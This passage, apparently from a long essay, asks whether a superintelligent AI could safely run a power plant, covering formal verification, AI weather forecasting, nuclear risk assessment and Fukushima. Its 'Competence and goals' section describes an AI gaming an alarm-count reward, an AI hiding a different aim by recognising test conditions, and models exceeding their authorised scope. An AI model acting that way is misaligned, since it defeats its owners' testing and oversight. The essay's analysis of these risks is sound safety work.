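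Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe systems, replies in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has to verify software in general, because engineers can design a system so that a proof about it is possible. For example, a program that reads ten sensors and looks up a valve setting in a table will always halt, and a person with enough patience can check every entry.

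One of the paper's examples now supports this reply. It describes attempts to sort very small programs, with five internal states each, into those that stop and those that run forever. At the time, there were about 40 that no one had been able to classify. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. No general method can do this for programs of every size, but it was still possible to prove which of these programs stop.

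Alfonseca and colleagues mention that engineers use proofs about restricted programs for train scheduling, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, since it has to take in the state of the whole world. That may be true of the AI itself, but it is much less obviously true of the equipment between the AI and the valves it controls, which could be simple enough for a proof even if the AI was not.

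Two later results have a similar scope. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that three properties are incompatible: a system never makes a false claim, people assume that it never does, and it always matches or exceeds human ability. The result depends heavily on the words "never" and "always", and a power station needs neither. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified versions of checking the meaning of one's own output are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Many scheduling problems are also NP-complete, but airlines solve them well enough to produce timetables.

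### Competence and goals

Even an AI that understood the plant perfectly could pursue something other than the plant's safety.

This needn't involve malice. Suppose a utility rewards its AI for generating electricity and keeping the number of alarms low. An AI that understood the plant only moderately well might earn the reward by running it carefully. One that understood it perfectly might find that it could hold the temperature a fraction of a degree below the alarm setting for months, which would generate more power but slowly ruin the pipes. The alarm count was a good sign of the plant's health until the utility made it a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. In cases like this, more knowledge makes the outcome worse because it helps the system find the gap between what its owners asked for and what they wanted.

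*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this gap and a second problem: developers might specify the right goal and the system might still fail to adopt it, for instance by learning to take control of whatever delivers its reward. Some capable systems have already gone beyond what people asked of them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their leading models had exceeded their authorised scope.

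Testing is much better at finding incompetence than at finding a wrong goal. An AI that mishandles one rehearsed emergency in 1,000 has only about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 rehearsals without a mistake, so a perfect score is strong evidence against that kind of fault. But suppose the owners think there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI has some other aim and understands that it has to pass the tests first. Because such an AI would get the same perfect score as a loyal one, the chance is still 1 per cent after 10,000 rehearsals. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system could hide a different aim during testing by recognising features that occur only in tests. A system with an excellent understanding of a plant would presumably be good at noticing when it was in a simulator.

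Testing also misses more ordinary failures. According to the same paper, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

This argument shows that tests may not change the odds, but it doesn't establish what the odds are. A suspicion that no test could weaken isn't evidence. Utilities have always faced the possibility that a trusted engineer is a saboteur, and they manage it by vetting people and not letting anyone act alone. People also have a fair idea of what other people want, from their own experience of being human. For AI systems, developers have some evidence from how they trained them and from research into their internal workings. People who take the fourth position and those who are less worried disagree about whether that evidence justifies odds of one in a million, 1 per cent or 20 per cent, and nobody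 has a good way to settle the question.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The main constructive reply is to prove limits on what the AI can do, so that its owners don't have to judge its character. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call this guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. Where a full proof isn't possible, the verifier may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of failure.

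A made-up example shows how the parts fit together. A tank can hold 100 cubic metres of a dangerous liquid, and the specification is that it never overflows. In the world model, liquid enters at up to 2 cubic metres a minute, and a drain can remove 3 a minute but takes five minutes to open. An AI may control the inflow freely, provided a simple device starts to open the drain when the contents reach 88 cubic metres. The proof is that at most 10 cubic metres can enter while the drain is opening, so the contents never exceed 98, and they fall once the drain is open.

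The proof holds whatever the AI's goals are, so it deals with the problem of goals, at least for overflowing tanks. It also deals with part of the checking problem, without a 300,000-year wait. A real plant would need a far longer proof, which might take a superintelligence to find, but checking a proof is mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of code can do it, so people need to understand only the checker.

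The model can also include people. Nobody can predict what each operator will do, but the modeller can list every action an operator could take and require the proof to hold for all of them. The tank's proof does this for anyone who turns the inflow valve.

Dalrymple and colleagues see this as ordinary engineering progress. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent. They accept that a specification for a general-purpose assistant is very hard to write, because harm is a vague idea and its formal definitions are still theoretical proposals. A specification for a plant is easier, because its owners can set limits on temperature, pressure and radioactive release, and engineers have written models by hand for systems such as aircraft controllers. But a reactor that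 never starts would satisfy a specification that covered only safety, so the owners would also have to state what they want from the plant.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that chaos and complexity make an adequate world model impossible. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI that could endanger humanity with elaborate plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so such a picture must be possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. The second answer doesn't carry over well to a hazardous plant, because wrecking one takes much less knowledge than guaranteeing its safety. The third is right, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

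They also give a formula for the effect of a faulty model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof of safety over n steps will stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step is an hour, a plant that runs for 60 years goes through about 526,000 steps. To be 99 per cent sure of safety, the owners would need ε to be about one in 52 million. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model was that good would take nearly 18,000 years of observation without a single discrepancy. So the statistical limit returns, though in a milder form, because small discrepancies show up in sensor readings long before they cause an accident, and a modeller who isn't sure of a quantity can allow a wide range for it.

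### The British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the idea. Its programme started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

The plan has since changed a good deal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that AI had advanced faster than the agency expected. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for specialised AI systems into general tools for modelling and proof. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, which include plants and power grids, and turned to cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million.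 The first-phase projects on physical systems will run to completion, and grid balancing is still among the possible demonstrations. ARIA gives the pace of AI as its reason, so the change isn't evidence that the method fails on physical systems, but it does postpone the attempt to test whether it works on them.

Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). She writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She also doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. The programme's alternative is to train a second network to produce a certificate, such as an energy-like quantity that always falls as the grid settles. Finding such a quantity is hard, but checking that it always falls is much easier. Ammann expects that as AI takes over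 the work of proof, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, and people will have to audit these.

Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, has moved further. *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with him by The Cognitive Revolution, describes his turn towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, as a route to AI systems aligned with people. This approach would rely on AI systems having good goals, which guaranteed safe AI was meant to make unnecessary.

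### A proof covers only the model

Andrew Dickson makes the best-known objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the world isn't one. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but their proofs didn't cover the parachute, the weather or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so flawless code would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

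The tank has the same weakness. If a contractor fits a larger pipe and the inflow can reach 2.5 cubic metres a minute, 12.5 cubic metres will enter while the drain is opening and the tank will overflow. The proof is still valid, but only for a tank with the original pipe. Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point in 1993, and in 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

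Dickson also argues that, in practice, someone who buys a machine with a proof attached has to know that the proof describes that machine, down to the wiring, which takes continual physical inspection. Nuclear plant owners may be among the few who would accept this, since they already inspect everything.

Some of Dickson's critics think he attacked a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. He discusses proving that a piece of DNA can't harm anyone, which would mean simulating whole human bodies, while their example is proving that a machine can't synthesise certain listed pathogens. A similar distinction applies in an industrial plant. One commenter on the post, who likes formal proofs but sides with Dickson, thinks a programmer could prove that a controller will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that it will never contribute to harm anywhere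 would require a list of everything that could go wrong in the rest of the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls some of the proposed modelling "wildly past the state of the art", though his examples come from biology, which is much harder to model than pipes and pumps.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers' models are based on them. Others in the discussion doubt that this helps. One argues that nobody who knew only the fundamental laws could predict how water freezes under high pressure, and that engineers mostly use measurements and add generous margins for what they can't derive. Reactor engineers do this, and their formulas for boiling water come largely from experiments.

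Dickson also expects AI to give major help with the modelling only once it is superintelligent, which he considers too late. A utility that was offered a superintelligence would have that help. The system could write a far better model of the plant than any engineer could, along with a proof based on that model, and the checker would confirm every step of the proof. But the engineers would still have to judge whether the model left anything out, and the model would come from the same system they were trying to check. If someone had verified Chernobyl's shutdown system against a model that omitted the graphite below the rods, the proof would have passed.

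## How far AI has extended prediction of weather and world events

A superintelligence running a plant could plan only as far ahead as it could forecast, and people disagree about how much it could improve on today's forecasts. Weather is the best test because physicists know the equations that govern the air, forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and meteorologists estimated the limit of prediction at about two weeks long before AI could forecast. AI has since matched the best conventional methods, so that estimate can be compared with AI's results.

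### Learning from old weather

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and solves the equations of fluid motion on a supercomputer, one short step after another. AI models do without the equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the method that the leading models share. Developers train a neural network on about 40 years of records until it can turn the weather at one moment into the weather some 6 to 24 hours later:

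weather at t + Δt = network(weather at t)

The network makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as its next input. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, works in six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

AI weather models are trained mostly on reanalyses, in which meteorologists combine old observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere. The AI models have therefore learned partly from physics-based models, even though nobody programmed the equations into them.

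Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures, and that leading forecasting centres are putting them into service. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this advantage holds for forecasts of up to ten days, and that the AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

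AI has improved the speed of weather forecasting much more than its accuracy. Selz and Craig write that Pangu-Weather, an AI model published in 2023, was the first to outperform the leading European model, though only slightly. Forecasters usually consider a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts stay useful by that standard for 9.3 days.

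Forecasts that take little computing power can be run hundreds of times from slightly different starting points. This would help a grid operator see how much wind power might vary on a given day next week. But that day was already within the two-week forecasting horizon, so the benefit doesn't come from predicting further ahead.

### A month ahead, with hindsight

The most striking claim of a longer horizon comes from two atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, asked whether a better description of today's weather could make GraphCast's forecasts last longer. They took 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and treated each one as follows:

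1. Run GraphCast from the reanalysis for that moment and compare the forecast with what the weather went on to do.
2. Trace the error back through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced it.
3. Make those changes and repeat, up to 100 times, then extend the forecast by three days and start again.

The adjusted starting states cut the forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days for a subset of 61 dates. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

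Step 1 requires the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict, so none of these was a forecast in the ordinary sense. Someone who has filmed a pinball's whole path can work out precisely how the player launched it, but that doesn't help predict the next ball. Vonich and Hakim claim to have shown that starting states exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month, but they leave open whether anyone could find those states in time to use them.

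Extending forecasts by measuring the starting weather more accurately appears very hard. Vonich and Hakim stopped most of their runs at 14 days because longer ones needed finer adjustments to the starting state than 32-bit arithmetic allows. That limit is about seven significant digits, which is already more than any weather station measures for temperature. They also found that small errors in GraphCast double roughly once a day. At that rate, extending a forecast from 10 days to 27 by measurement alone would require starting errors about 130,000 times smaller. Part of the correction did carry over from date to date, as adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state reduced forecast error by 1 to 2 per cent.

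The adjustments may also have made up for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the starting data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. A sceptic could suspect that the procedure had found inputs that exploit quirks of GraphCast to produce the right answers. Vonich and Hakim reply that such inputs would have to keep working for 56 consecutive six-hour steps. They add that the average adjustment makes physical sense, since it strengthens a tropical circulation that other researchers think is too weak in the reanalysis.

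In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and made small corrections to GraphCast's network. This improved the forecasts about as much as correcting the starting state had. When they allowed both kinds of correction, many different mixtures worked equally well, so a good fit to past weather could not separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model.

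Vonich and Hakim used a second model, Pangu-Weather, to check changes to GraphCast's starting state. They accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise allowed only changes to GraphCast's network. This reduced the gap between how much the new starting states helped the two models from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. The test also used hindsight, and both models learned from the same reanalysis, so they may share its mistakes. Engineers at a plant could do something similar by keeping two independently built models of it.

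### Errors that grow too slowly

The two-week estimate rests on the fast growth of tiny errors in turbulent air, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. The effect begins in thunderstorms and eventually changes the weather over whole continents. If AI models don't reproduce it, they are poor evidence of how far ahead anyone could forecast.

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model, with ICON, a physics-based model that the German Weather Service helped to develop. Both models ran sets of forecasts from 26 June 2021, when storms were building over North America, with slightly different starting conditions. In one set, the starting differences were as large as the uncertainty in today's measurements, and they grew at roughly the same rate in both models.

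In the other set, the differences started a thousand times smaller. They grew very rapidly in ICON for the first few hours, but in Pangu-Weather they grew at nearly the same rate as the larger differences had. After three days, the variance between Pangu-Weather's forecasts was about 100,000 times too small, so their winds differed by only about 1/300 as much as they should have.

Selz and Craig's later study covered six AI models, among them GraphCast and one that combines a neural network with conventional equations. None reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts, also from a single starting date. Errors spread to larger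 scales in all four, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly.

Selz and Craig also measured how much forecasts would improve with better starting data. In ICON, reducing the starting errors steadily extended the forecast until the errors were about a tenth of today's level. After that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days by their measure. In Pangu-Weather and several other AI models, it never levelled off. A government that used Pangu-Weather to decide how much to spend on satellites would conclude that better data could keep extending forecasts without limit.

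ICON's results allow a rough estimate of what a superintelligence could gain. With starting errors of today's size, the variance between ICON's forecasts grew at a rate of about 1.7 per day. Cutting the errors to a tenth reduces the variance a hundredfold, so the extra time is

ln(100) / 1.7 ≈ 2.7 days

A system that estimated the state of the atmosphere ten times more accurately than today's weather services would forecast just under three days further ahead. If ICON models the atmosphere correctly, this limit applies to any forecaster, however intelligent.

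Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly in the real atmosphere, in which case AI models are correct to leave the effect out. They point out that GraphCast, an AI model, followed the real weather for a month, which should have been impossible if thunderstorms made the weather unpredictable after two weeks. But they had chosen GraphCast's starting state using knowledge of that month's weather. No direct experiment can settle the matter, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same state. For now, the evidence that AI can make useful forecasts beyond two weeks is much weaker than the evidence that it improves forecasts within two weeks.

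Hassanzadeh and colleagues have a good explanation of why AI models can forecast so well and still fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. The training records leave out small, fast processes such as individual thunderstorms. The networks learn the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather without having to track the errors that grow inside them.

Researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on records of a standard simplified model of the atmosphere, and varied how complete the records were. The model has 8 slow variables that represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that represent small-scale processes. The network trained on complete records reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on the least complete records. Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate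 networks, showed the same trade-off. Its network that forecasts in one-hour steps had more realistic error growth than the 24-hour one, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

So a forecaster can sometimes do better by leaving out details. That is encouraging for running a plant on partial knowledge, provided the missing details don't matter. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that they might matter in extreme weather.

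### Storms stronger than any in the records

A coastal power station with three days' warning of a severe hurricane can shut down, fill its diesel tanks and bring in extra crew. Its owner cares much more about how accurate the forecast is that week than about its average accuracy over the year.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model can predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They use the term "grey swans" for events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the records. Meteorologists rate tropical cyclones from category 1 to category 5. Category 3 begins at sustained winds of about 178 km/h and category 5 at about 252 km/h.

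Sun and colleagues trained five versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that forecasts in six-hour steps, on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data, another with every cyclone of category 3 or above removed worldwide, and others with such storms removed only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

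All the versions forecast global weather with about equal accuracy. But the researchers report on the website of their group, envfluids, that the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any it had trained on. Training on weaker storms had not taught it how a much stronger one develops.

The equal scores on global weather are at least as worrying as the failure. If one forecast in 1,000 involves a very strong cyclone and a model's error is ten times larger in those cases, its average error rises by only 0.9 per cent, which is easy to miss. An owner who chose a forecasting system by its overall record could pick one that fails when a very strong cyclone is approaching and an accurate forecast matters most.

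The regional versions did better. A network that had seen strong storms in one ocean showed some ability to forecast them in another where it had seen none. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that AI models have learned from similar events elsewhere in this way, which effectively gives them much more experience, and cite a study of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. This suggests that an AI could learn about a rare fault at one plant from other plants that have had it, but it is less reassuring about faults that no plant has had.

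FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues' experiment covered only cyclones, but more recent work broadly agrees. A 2026 paper by Zhongwei Zhang and others, cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, found that physics-based models still outperform AI models on record-breaking extremes. Physics-based models have the same advantage Fermi had with his pile, since the equations of fluid motion apply to a storm of any strength, whether or not anyone has recorded one like it.

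For this reason the experiment is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would also know the equations. It could run a conventional model alongside a learned one, notice that a storm was unlike any in the learned model's training data, and rely on the equations instead. The result applies more directly to an AI that learns to run a plant from its operating logs alone, since those logs cover years of normal operation and probably no meltdowns. The experiment also shows that more computing power would not have been enough, because the records contained too few extreme storms to learn from. A superintelligence would face the same shortage of examples wherever it lacked reliable equations.

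### Forecasting what people will do

Political events follow no known equations. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting such events. They think the events are too uncertain for extra intelligence to help much. Prospect magazine reports that they expect AI to stay bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions.

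Forecasting tournaments test how well AI can predict world events. Entrants give probabilities for questions such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Dan Gardner, co-author of *Superforecasting*, writes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that at the end of 2024 no AI had reached even 100th place in one of the major competitions. AI systems have risen quickly in the rankings since then. In January 2026, an AI called Mantic finished fourth in the Fall Cup run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of 99 per cent of the human entrants and higher than any AI had previously ranked in a major general tournament.

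This result is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do *much* better than the best people. Mantic did about as well as they did, and three of them beat it. A ranking also doesn't measure how large the differences were, and luck affects any single tournament. But AI systems rose from outside the top 100 to fourth place in little more than a year, and nothing in the results suggests that they will stop at the human level. If AI systems finish well ahead of every human entrant in the next few tournaments, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about ordinary questions.

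They could still be right about revolutions, because tournaments are bad at testing forecasts of rare events. Suppose a tournament has questions on 100 unrelated events, each with a one in 1,000 chance of happening. There is a 90 per cent chance that none will happen. If none does, an entrant who called them all impossible will score slightly better than one who gave the right probabilities. The organisers would need 10,000 such questions to expect even ten of the events to happen.

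A tournament win by a superintelligence would therefore be good evidence that it could forecast next month's electricity demand or an election result, but much weaker evidence that it could forecast the human events that endanger power plants. A 2012 risk assessment for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine would have needed a probability that a foreign army would occupy it within ten years, as Russian troops did in March 2022. A superintelligence might have given a higher probability than anyone else, but its owners would have had almost no record of similar forecasts by which to judge that estimate.

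## Whether a controller can know what its model leaves out

An analyst could not have estimated the probability that the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant would be occupied unless someone had first thought of the possibility. Completeness uncertainty comes from leaving out events like this. An omitted event adds nothing to a plant's calculated risk, however likely it is. A superintelligence could list far more possible causes of an accident than any team of engineers, but the additional causes help only if they include the ones that matter.

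### What analysts do about gaps

Analysts already know of some large gaps in their models. Drouin and colleagues note that a plant may have no probabilistic model of earthquakes, or none of accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down. Analysts also have no agreed way to estimate how ageing equipment or a badly organised company affects risk, so their assessments typically leave both out.

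When analysts know that an assessment omits a hazard, they first ask whether that hazard could affect the plant at all. If it could, they make a pessimistic estimate of the risk it adds. Suppose the assessment omits aircraft crashes, and records suggest that an airliner would hit the reactor building at most once in 10 million years. The analyst can assume that every such crash would melt the core. Crashes would then add at most one in 10 million to the yearly risk of a meltdown. That is 1 per cent of the plant's total risk if the total is one in 100,000, so the omission hardly matters.

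This method works only for a hazard that someone has named and whose frequency has a known upper limit. A superintelligence could screen thousands of hazards that analysts now skip for lack of time, and could probably name some that nobody has thought of. But neither the AI nor its owners could use the method to show that the list of hazards was complete.

### Counting melted cores

If the omissions were small, cores would melt about as often as the assessments predict. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites the physicist M.V. Ramana on two very low predictions. Areva claimed one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors, and Westinghouse claimed one in about two million years for its AP1000.

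The observed rate of core damage depends on which accidents one counts and how. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The lower figure counts the three reactors that melted at Fukushima as one event, and the higher figure counts them separately. Including less well-known accidents raises the count to eight in a little over 15,000 reactor-years.

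Several regulators set an objective of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants. If that were the true rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 1.5 accidents on average. The table shows how surprising each accident count would be at that rate.

| Accidents counted | Observed rate, in reactor-years | Chance of at least this many at a true rate of one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Fukushima counts once) | One in 5,000 | 19 per cent |
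| 5 (Fukushima counts three times) | One in 3,000 | 2 per cent |
| 8 (wider count) | One in 1,900 | 0.02 per cent |

Whether the same history looks unremarkable or damning therefore depends on the count used. The last column also assumes that accidents happen independently, but at Fukushima one tsunami wrecked three reactors. This makes the 2 per cent too harsh a test of the regulators' objective. Fukushima also exposes a weakness in assessing reactors one at a time, because a common-cause failure can affect a whole site.

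Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses with very high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions. If accidents happened once in 1.6 million reactor-years, the chance of three or more by now would be about one in seven million. However, the accidents happened in older designs, and no EPR or AP1000 has melted down, so the record can't directly refute a figure for a new design. It is better evidence against the method behind the industry's analyses. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies have almost universally found that such assessments greatly underestimate the risk, and *Exploring the limits* found that they underestimate the frequency of nuclear events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

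Defenders of the method think these comparisons are too crude. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, explain that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started their project to answer two complaints made after Fukushima. The first was that the assessments gave much lower accident rates than those recorded worldwide. He was concerned that this complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis. The second was that no assessment had predicted what happened at Fukushima. He thought this complaint misunderstood what such models are for.

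Defenders also argue that reactors differ and that the industry fixes what each accident reveals, so old accidents are weak evidence about today's plants. Rose and Sweeting looked for this learning and found few or no learning effects, depending on the database. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents, they relied on lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. A real improvement could be hard to see in such data. The record is therefore consistent with modern plants being much safer than old ones, but it does not support the idea that omitted factors are negligible.

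### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A risk figure gives the chance of an accident only if the analysis behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other case:

total risk = (risk if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose analysts put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but one analysis in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the chance of a disaster when the analysis is flawed is one in 100. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes about one in a million to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes ten in a million, for a total of 11 in a million. More work on the original calculation would hardly help. Even if the analysts improved the plant until their own figure was one in a billion, the total would fall only to about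 ten in a million.

Error rates in other fields offer a rough check on whether one in 1,000 is a reasonable chance of a flaw in a reactor assessment. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. They also report that hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Biomedical papers and drug doses are not much like a reactor assessment, which many specialists review, but their error rates make a flaw rate of one in a million hard to believe.

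Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for ordinary risks, extra uncertainty could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the analysts think. But when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher. They also argue that the problem isn't hopeless, even though some chance of a flaw will always remain, because a second, independent argument can greatly reduce that chance. If two analyses each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls back to about one in a million.

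Ord and colleagues split flaws into three kinds: errors of calculation, a model that does not fit the case, and a mistaken theory behind the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of the first kind, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric. A superintelligence would almost never make such an error, and it would choose better models. If it cut the chance of a flaw to one in 10,000, the total in the example would drop from 11 in a million to two in a million. But an AI trained on human science could have learned the same false theories as the analysts.

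### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with Three Mile Island as his main example, that a plant can fail without any serious error by its designers or operators. Small failures that are harmless on their own eventually combine in ways nobody expected, and in a tightly coupled system failures spread before anyone can understand them.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe the dilemma this creates for managers. Central control keeps everyone working to the same plan, while local control lets the people on the spot act quickly, and an organisation can't fully have both. Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations do manage both, and run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations put safety first, duplicate important functions,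 train constantly and let local staff decide, while a strong shared culture keeps those decisions consistent.

Both sides may be right over different lengths of time. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who point out that an inevitable accident does not matter in practice if it would take longer to happen than the system will last. But a long period without accidents makes people complacent. They take shortcuts, drift away from the written procedures, and are not ready when an unusual event requires them to work closely together again.

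A superintelligence would weaken Perrow's argument considerably. Whether an interaction is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI that had studied every drawing of a plant would understand many interactions that baffle a crew. It could also coordinate the whole plant while attending to each pump. However, Williams and Yampolskiy argue that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and therefore normal accidents more likely.

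In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began using controllers that adjusted their own settings as they ran. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate violently, and then settled down again. While the plant was running smoothly, its readings contained too little information to determine the controller's internal estimates, so the estimates drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller recovered. An AI that kept learning during years of uneventful operation could drift in the same way, and its good performance would hide the problem.

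In *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), the sociologist John Downer describes a different kind of failure, the epistemic accident, which happens when engineers had good reason to believe something that turned out to be false. In April 1988, a large section of roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. The aircraft's designers had expected a crack in the skin to stop at a reinforcing strap, where a small flap would open and let the pressure out gently. They had not expected many tiny cracks to join up. The accident required no complicated interaction, and tests offered limited protection because engineers choose them using the same beliefs.

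The Aloha accident is not a clear enough example for Downer's argument. The American accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance for missing the damage, and the aviation regulator had ordered inspections of some of the aircraft's joints the year before the accident. Someone who had read every maintenance record and service bulletin might well have grounded the aircraft. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is a better example. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, largely because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. A superintelligence might have doubted that assumption, but it would probably have sought a measurement before replacing it.

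### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The three running reactors shut down and the backup diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high hit the plant. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. Seawater disabled the diesel generators, the switchboards and, at reactors 1 and 2, the batteries that powered the gauges. Three cores melted over the following days.

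The table lists what the station's safety case left out or got wrong.

| Omitted factor | Did anyone know? | Could existing data have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tsunami well above 10 metres | Yes. TEPCO's own calculation in 2008 gave up to 15.7 metres | Yes |
| One flood cutting all power to several reactors | Yes. TEPCO and the regulator had discussed it by 2006 | Yes |
| A cooling device at reactor 1 shutting itself off when its control power failed | It followed from the wiring, but the crew did not realise that it had happened | Yes, from the drawings |
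| Hydrogen from reactor 3 reaching reactor 4's building through shared pipes and exploding there | Apparently not | Yes, from the drawings |
| A magnitude 9 earthquake on that stretch of the fault | Most seismologists thought it could not happen | Partly |

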